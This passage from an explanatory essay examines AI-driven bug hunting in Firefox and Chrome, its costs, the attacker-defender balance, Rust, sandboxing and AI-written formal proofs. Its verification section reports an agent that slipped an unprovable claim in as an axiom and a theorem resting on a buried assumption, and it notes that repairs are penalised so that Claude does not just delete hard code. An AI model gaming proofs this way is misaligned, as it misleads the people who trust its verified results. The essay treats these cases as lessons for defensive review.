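Mozilla then built its own system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Each agent searched one file for a bug and had to build a test case that triggered it. Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be practical.

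Mozilla used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, to find 271 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, about two and a half times the total for 2025.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of them. The AI system found about 345, including some that other models found. The remaining 37 or so came from older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

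Mozilla bases its ratings on the kind of crash a bug causes and doesn't usually build an attack to see whether one would work, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws. The AI system's logs contained many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had already closed with one design change.

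Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) warn against reading much into the bugs' age, because an old bug may be useless to an attacker, and someone may have known about it privately for years.

### Chrome and later models

Google had a similar experience with Chrome. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. A bug Google found earlier in the year had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker read files on a user's computer.

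Google scans the code repeatedly because a model can find different bugs each time and because newer models find more. It also gives its agents the project's entire history and a list of past flaws. Fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of the program, so AI search hasn't replaced it.

Later models have continued to find flaws in Firefox. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed ones and had suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

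A big company can now afford a single pass over a large program. Pesoli and colleagues cite an Anthropic campaign in which 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. At $20 a run, one run for each of 6,000 files would cost $120,000. The run that found the campaign's best-known bug, in the OpenBSD operating system, cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. One pass covers every file but may still miss many of the bugs.

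### What a confirmed flaw costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of machine search into five stages: generating reports, validating them, proving what an attacker could do with each flaw, packaging a fix with tests, and triage. Triage here includes deciding what to fix first, reviewing the fix and releasing it. The cost of each confirmed flaw is

(cost of generating + cost of validating) / (number of reports × share that are real)

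Suppose a model generates 1,000 reports for $10,000, and 20% of them are real. An expert who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each report. The team pays $110,000 for 200 confirmed flaws, or $550 each. Even if the model were free, checking would still cost $500 per confirmed flaw. Doubling the share of real reports to 40% would lower the cost from $550 to $275.

The 20% in this example is close to the Firefox result of 22 flaws from 112 reports, which Pesoli and colleagues treat as an acceptance rate of 19.6%. That figure probably makes the model look less accurate than it was, because Mozilla had asked for unchecked crashes, and many of the other 90 reports presumably described real bugs that didn't affect security.

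After paying $550, the team knows about a flaw but hasn't fixed it. The next table adds the later stages, using invented times. Its last column shows the cost if automated tests cut the checking time from an hour to six minutes.

| Stage | Work | Total cost | Per real flaw | Per real flaw, automated checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | 1,000 reports | $10,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Validate | 1 hour per report | $100,000 | $500 | $50 |
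| Prove impact | 2 hours per real flaw | $40,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Package a fix | 4 hours per real flaw | $80,000 | $400 | $400 |
| Triage | 4 hours per real flaw | $80,000 | $400 | $400 |
| All stages | | $310,000 | $1,550 | $1,100 |

With automated checking, about 90% of the cost comes from work on real flaws, which a more accurate search can't reduce. A search that finds more flaws raises the total cost.

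Teams can save time on the later stages too. Mozilla mostly skips proving impact because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. Google has AI agents draft several possible fixes, choose the best one and write tests before a developer reviews the fix.

Nobody has published the hours people actually spent on a whole campaign. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each of the 112 Firefox reports took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, which puts the cost of checking alone at $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. They want future reports of AI-discovered flaws to disclose the hours people spent on checking and review, along with the cost of failed runs. Without those figures, it is hard to judge from a count of flaws whether a search was worth the money.

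### More reports than maintainers can handle

By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Sorting each report used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more, most of it an expert's time. An automated system now removes duplicates, tries to reproduce each bug and sends it to the right developer. Google estimates this saves hundreds of developer hours a month.

Reports have also improved. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, says that most AI reports to an open-source project in 2025 were likely to be "slop". A report in 2026 probably describes a real bug, though it often misstates how serious the bug is. Better reports waste less of a maintainer's time but create more work, because a maintainer can't responsibly ignore them.

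At Mozilla, over 100 people contributed code to the spring repairs. Firefox's engineers now spend 27% of their effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

A small project has no such reserves. In the earlier example, packaging and triage for 200 flaws take 1,600 hours, which would take a volunteer working five hours a week more than six years. Pesoli and colleagues argue that companies that depend on open-source code should help pay for this work, since maintainers otherwise do it unpaid.

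One figure suggests that the backlog is already large. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, an automated news summary, says that Anthropic scanned 23,000 open-source repositories and identified 6,200 serious flaws, of which only about 100 had patches. The summary doesn't make clear how many of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, or how long the maintainers had to respond, so slow reporting may explain the lack of patches as much as slow repair does.

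Ben Asher and colleagues recommend reviewing AI-written fixes as closely as any outsider's code, even when the fixes pass tests showing that the flaw is gone and the program still works. A rushed fix can break something else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the flood of AI-discovered flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly, 何 reports.

### Whom cheap search favours

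Holley, who wrote Mozilla's April announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, argues that defenders will gain in the long run. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. When finding one took months of expert work, attackers had the advantage because they could concentrate their effort. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Holley as saying that closing the gap between what machines and people can find "erodes the attacker's long-term advantage by making all discoveries cheap".

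Defenders have other advantages. They always have the source code, even when the public doesn't, and they know how the program is supposed to work. They can search the code before its release, and a repair protects every user who installs it. They may also get the best models first, as Mozilla did.

But that head start is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

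Repairing flaws before an attacker searches for them makes the attacker's search more expensive. Suppose an attacker runs the same search as in the earlier example, at the same prices, on a program with 200 real flaws among 1,000 reports. The attacker can stop at the first real flaw, which takes about five reports and costs about $550. If the defender has already repaired 180 of the flaws, the attacker must check about 39 reports, which costs $4,300. If only one flaw is left, the average is about 400 reports and $44,000.

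So each repair makes the next flaw more expensive to find, and the last few repairs raise the cost the most. But $44,000 is still little compared with what a good attack can be worth. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered up to $3 million in 2024 for attacks on Chrome. Such prices are for complete, reliable attacks that get through every layer of protection, and finding one flaw is only part of building one.

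Attackers have a simpler job than defenders because they can use the same tools without having to write a fix, check that nothing else breaks or persuade anyone to install an update. Publishing a fix can help them, because it shows where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly AI could use published fixes to build exploits. Given 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. The median gap between a fix becoming public and its release to users was 19 days. The test ran the engine on its own, so an attack on the complete browser would also have had to get past the sandbox.

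Attackers don't need a restricted model either. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before the fixes reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

Mass repair makes this problem worse until users get the fixes. If Mozilla published 423 fixes a month and each took 19 days to reach users, about 268 fixes would be public but not yet released at any given time, compared with about 16 at 25 fixes a month. Cutting the delay to a week would lower the larger number to about 99. These figures are rough because 19 days is a median for one part of the browser and the most urgent fixes go out sooner.

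Both browser makers have responded by releasing fixes faster. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Google is testing two security releases a week and is working on ways to update Chrome without a restart, since many people put off restarting. Most software gets fixes more slowly. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial control systems, which may get updates only during fixed maintenance periods.

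Records of real attacks give each side some support. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, showing that by the end of 2025 attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published that year. But of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers use in 2025, about 29% were used on or before the day they were published. Faster updates would have come too late for many of those, and finding the flaws first might have been the only defence. Attackers also had other ways into companies, such as stolen passwords, which were about as common as software flaws in one large set of incidents.

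These figures predate the strongest current models. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues thought defenders had the advantage because Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, had produced two crude exploits in a test with some of the browser's protections removed. They didn't expect this advantage to last long. The results from Xiao and colleagues three months later suggest they were right, although those tests used a different model and supplied it with published fixes.

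For now, easy automated search probably helps defenders who can repair hundreds of flaws a month and update their users' software automatically, but also attackers who target software with unpaid maintainers or slow updates. Repairing flaws quickly matters as much as finding them, as it does in Majumdar and Chavan's model of deterrence.

### Do repeated searches find fewer flaws?

The defenders' long-term case depends on repairs reducing the number of flaws left in the code. If they do, repeated searches of the same code should find fewer each time. Suppose the first search finds 300 flaws, the team fixes them, and a second search with the same tool finds 90. If each search finds the same share of the remaining flaws, that share is 70%, because the second search found 30% as many as the first. The program therefore started with about 430 flaws and will have about 40 left once the team fixes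 the 90.

Even this result would cover only flaws the tool can find. The remaining flaws would probably be harder to find than average, so there would probably be more of them than the calculation suggests.

The public numbers for Firefox are not this clean.

| Firefox result in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | Flaws found in two weeks |
| Mythos Preview, April | 271 | Flaws fixed in one release |
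| All methods, April | 423 | Flaws fixed in one month |
| Firefox 159, October | 167 | Flaws fixed in one release |
| GPT-6 Cyber, by November | 81 | Flaws nobody had disclosed before |

The October figure comes from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). It is lower than the 271 that Mythos Preview alone contributed to Firefox 150, but Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so each one should contain fewer fixes even if flaws are just as common. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each memory error it finds itself, instead of grouping many under one entry. They warn that counts of published entries aren't a reliable measure of security.

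Chrome's figures have the same problem. Google (2026) lists 327 security fixes in the August release of Chrome 152, compared with the record 429 that 何 reports for June. Two figures can't establish a trend, especially while Google is changing its release schedule. The number of fixes also depends on how many engineers are available, so it can fall even as unfixed flaws increase.

The Firefox figures do show that a better model can find many flaws that an earlier one missed. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws only weeks after Mozilla had fixed most of those Opus 4.6 had reported. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 more after Mozilla had repaired hundreds. In May, Mozilla said it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, though it was pleased with the progress.

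A team could fairly easily test directly whether a program is running out of flaws. It would search one fixed version with the same model until the model found nothing more, then search that version with a stronger model. If the stronger model found almost nothing, the flaws would be running out, but if it found hundreds more, the first model would only have exhausted the flaws it could recognise. No browser maker seems to have published such a test.

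Google says that scanning the whole codebase can't keep pace with Chrome's development, so it also has AI check changes as developers submit them. In May, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Scans of old code can also go out of date, because a small change elsewhere can make a previously safe function dangerous.

### Flaws that don't cause a crash

A whole-codebase search gives defenders another chance to find planted flaws that got through review, including ones in code that nobody has touched for years. But the best results so far are mostly for memory errors, where a crash gives an agent clear evidence of a flaw. A web page that shows an invoice to the wrong customer doesn't crash, so an agent has to know who is allowed to see the invoice to recognise the flaw.

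Pesoli and colleagues say such logic bugs are harder to search for systematically because they depend on what each program is supposed to do. A test harness that finds memory errors in one browser may work in another, but rules about who may see an invoice differ between companies.

Suppose a planted flaw has a 28% chance of getting through review, as in an earlier example, and a later search finds 70% of memory errors but only 10% of missing permission checks. A planted memory error then has about an 8% chance of surviving both, while a missing permission check has about a 25% chance. An attacker who knows this will choose the missing permission check. The team could write down who may do what in each part of the program and have agents test those rules directly, instead of repeating the search. Google already encourages Chrome's developers to add files that explain which parts of the code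 should trust which others.

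## Reducing the amount of code that must be trusted

A defender who can't examine everything can try to reduce the amount of code in which a flaw would matter, the last of Anderson's three options. Engineers call that code the trusted computing base, where "trusted" means that the system's security depends on the code, whether or not the code deserves trust. A team can shrink it by choosing a safer programming language, isolating parts of the program, or proving that the most important parts are correct.

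### Languages that rule out memory errors

In C and C++, a small flaw can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and an attacker may be able to use that to take control. Rust's compiler rejects most code with this kind of flaw, whether the author introduced it by accident or on purpose.

Google writes much of Android's new code in Rust. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android flaws for the first time.

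The total number of Android flaws fell by less than the number of memory errors. The security company ThreatDown reports that memory errors made up 76% of flaws at the start of a six-year period and 24% at the end. If these shares cover the same flaws as the counts, Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019 and up to 160 in 2024. Researchers may have looked harder for other flaws as memory errors became scarce.

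Google had found one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and it fixed that one before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust rate is based on a single flaw, but chance can't explain the gap. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, the Rust rate would be about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A better reason for caution is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the older C and C++ code.

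About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers can do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. If these lines had flaws at the same rate as C code, they would contain about 200. Because the blocks are marked, reviewers know where to look hardest for memory errors.

The compiler does nothing about the other 80% of flaws, such as the missing permission check on the invoice page.

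Writing new code in Rust instead of C++ seems to add little work for Google. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Google compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, though the tasks may have differed. Replacing old code takes more work. Google has replaced a few risky components, such as Chromium's code for reading fonts and PNG images, but Android still gained more C++ than it lost in 2025.

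### Making one flaw insufficient

Under privilege separation, developers split a program into parts and give each part only the access it needs. A messaging app, for example, has to decode pictures that strangers send. Decoders are complicated, so they are a likely place for a flaw, and in an undivided program that flaw could expose every message on the phone. Developers might instead run the decoder in a sandbox where it can receive a file and return an image, but can't open other files or use the network. An attacker who takes over the decoder then needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox.

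Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a usable flaw in the decoder and a 10% chance of getting one in the sandbox.

| Situation | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| No sandbox | 10% |
| Sandbox, independent flaws | 1% |
| Sandbox, and a 2% chance of one flaw that defeats both | 3% |
| Sandbox, and a 60% chance of the second flaw after getting the first | 6% |

The third row could describe a flaw in the operating system's kernel, the central program that enforces the sandbox. The fourth could describe an attacker who controls an account that can approve changes to both the sandbox and the code inside it. The two flaws would also be related if both parts included the same faulty dependency, or if one reviewer with a blind spot checked both. A team gets closer to the second row if different people approve changes to each part.

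Isolation also works much better when each part contains few flaws. Vander Stoep points out that attackers can chain flaws to get past otherwise solid defences. Suppose the decoder and the sandbox each contain 20 flaws, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one flaw in the decoder and a 77% chance of finding at least one in each part, so the sandbox hardly helps. With two flaws in each part, the chances are 19% and 3.6%. Removing nine tenths of the flaws therefore makes a break-in about five times less likely without a sandbox and 21 times less likely with one.

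In Android's one near miss with Rust, a flaw let a program write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator provided a second layer of defense. It surrounds blocks like that one with memory the program can't access, so the program would have crashed before an attacker could take it over.

A sandbox doesn't help when the flawed part already has the access an attacker wants. An invoice page, for example, has to read invoices, so an attacker can exploit a missing permission check there without finding a second flaw. Isolating the parts of a program also takes work, can slow the program down, and requires developers to check whatever the parts send each other. Gaynor's argument that defenders can win without removing every flaw relies partly on isolation, but isolation depends on the kernel, which is a large program in most systems.

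### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification can check such code more thoroughly than any reviewer. Someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks each step. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of lean-zip, a file-compression program. A proof shows that compressing any data with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, which tests could show only for the files tried.

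The classic case is seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, its developers finished proving that the code does only what its specification allows. If their assumptions hold, no program running on the kernel can make it crash or get stuck in an endless loop. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, which is more effort than most projects could commit.

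AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to write the proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. The verification took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. The theorem is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash it.

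Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is only a little over half a person-year. But the comparison with seL4 makes AI look better than it should. The seL4 team had to build many of its tools and proved some things that the xv6 proof leaves out, such as that every request to the kernel eventually finishes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts, and they wrote instructions three times as long as their paper. Several times, an agent worked for days without getting anywhere until they worked out a better design for it.

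They also verified a sandbox, proving that no program run in it can change any files except through ones that were already open for it. This is a much stronger guarantee than testers failing to find a way out. The proof doesn't cover whether one program can learn another's secrets.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a broader but shallower effort with the company Theorem, covering 123 open-source libraries. The process starts with each library's fuzz harness, a short program that feeds the library test inputs. Software turns the harness into a theorem that the compiled program doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes, and Claude tries to prove it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. Lim and colleagues explain that the system penalises repairs so that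 Claude doesn't simply remove whatever is hard to prove.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some in code that automated tests had exercised for years. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The checker can verify all of them, though no person could review that much text.

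Proofs can also cover some of what Rust's compiler can't check. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 217 lemmas (intermediate results) in a verification of four components of Rust's standard libraries. People had already worked out what to prove, which is often the hard part.

Agents do worse when they have to write both the program and the proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. It tended to try to prove each specification separately when it needed to build a shared set of lemmas first.

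### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A proof does not catch a flaw in the specification. Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that reads data in pieces. It should limit each read to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the total length as the limit. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. After the first read only 24 bytes remain, so the second runs 16 bytes past the end and may expose whatever is stored there.

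The library's fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The proof that this never crashes is valid for every input up to 64 megabytes, because the flaw appears only on a second read. Someone who sees the word "verified" might assume that the library is also safe to use in other ways. Lim and colleagues have published harnesses meant to cover every permitted sequence of calls to 29 libraries. Proving that these harnesses never crash is harder, because an agent has to reason about sequences of any length.

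A specification that demands too much is less dangerous than one that demands too little, because the proof fails and somebody investigates. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zeros, which makes it false. The proof checker Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it. A specification that demands too little is usually easier to prove, and no failed proof alerts anyone to the mistake.

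So people still have to review the specification, and how much work this saves depends on what they want to prove. "The program never crashes" is a very short specification, but it doesn't cover who may see an invoice. The full specification of seL4 is about a third as long as its C code when both use the same notation. That leaves much less to read, but review is still far from easy. Careful reviewers also miss errors. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in their test, and agents still found several errors by proving that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong.

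A theorem can also prove very little. One of the xv6 theorems was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

In another case, an agent couldn't prove a claim about creating files, so it added the claim as an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. An automatic report of all the axioms in use exposed this. The claim was unprovable because the kernel had a bug. Ye and colleagues similarly reject any proof that relies on an axiom they haven't approved. A team that accepts AI-written proofs needs this kind of check. Someone other than the author should also approve any change to the specification, since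 an attacker who can weaken it may be able to get malicious code accepted with a valid proof.

### Assumptions and the checker

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong with that kernel. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of low-level code in its ARM version, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the correct behaviour of the hardware. It doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing. It also assumes that devices such as disk controllers, which can write to memory directly, don't overwrite the kernel. A team using such devices has to verify their drivers too, or the isolation between programs may not hold.

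These lists are short compared with a whole operating system, but the items on them can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V processor model that their proof relied on. Assumptions can also restrict where a result applies. Anthropic's proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V that do one thing at a time, while most servers and PCs use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first complete proof for a Linux program on x86.

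The proof checker must still be trusted, and checkers can have bugs. Kleppmann (2025) is mostly right to argue in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if an AI system writes nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof. But Xena mentions a bug found in Lean in 2026 that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. Checking the same result with two different checkers reduces this risk. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proofs from one checker, Rocq, to Lean, and in the process found an error in how a tool had translated the processor model.

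Testing remains useful even for verified software. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for the Linux kernel that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Its developers still ran it on about 64 million deliberately altered inputs to test whether the compiled code behaved as their proof assumed, and it never crashed. The seL4 developers advise people who doubt a proof to worry about its assumptions before worrying about the checker, and the errors in the xv6 project support this.

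### Cheaper proofs and faster growth

AI makes proofs easier to maintain as well as to write. In the past, a small change to a verified program could require weeks of repairs to the proof. With xv6, changing the source alters the whole compiled program, yet an agent fixed all the proofs within several hours after each change.

The case for automatic rewriting is weaker. An agent can translate C into Rust, but Google's figures come mostly from people writing new code, so they don't show how safe a machine translation would be. The translation might contain many unsafe blocks, and if the C code lacked a permission check, the Rust code would too. Someone would also need to show that the new program behaves like the old one, which proofs may eventually help with.

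Agents already draft a large and growing share of GitHub's pull requests. *Formal Disco* (2026) argues that agents should write verified programs because people can't review code at this pace. But the xv6 project verified about 65 lines a day, including the time spent building its tools. At that rate, a typical Claude Code change of about 500 lines would take more than a week. Later projects can reuse the tools and should go faster, but most of them don't have a specification to start from. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say that deciding what to prove is now the bottleneck.

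How much code must be trusted depends on where new code goes. Suppose a team isolates most of a million-line program, so that its security depends on only 50,000 lines. If AI doubles the size of the program every year and the trusted part grows in proportion, the trusted part will reach a million lines in a little over four years. If the team keeps new features outside the trusted part, that part stays at 50,000 lines however big the program gets, and careful review or proof remains possible. For this to work, the team has to treat any change that enlarges the trusted part or gives an isolated part more access as a security decision, even a one-line change to a settings file.
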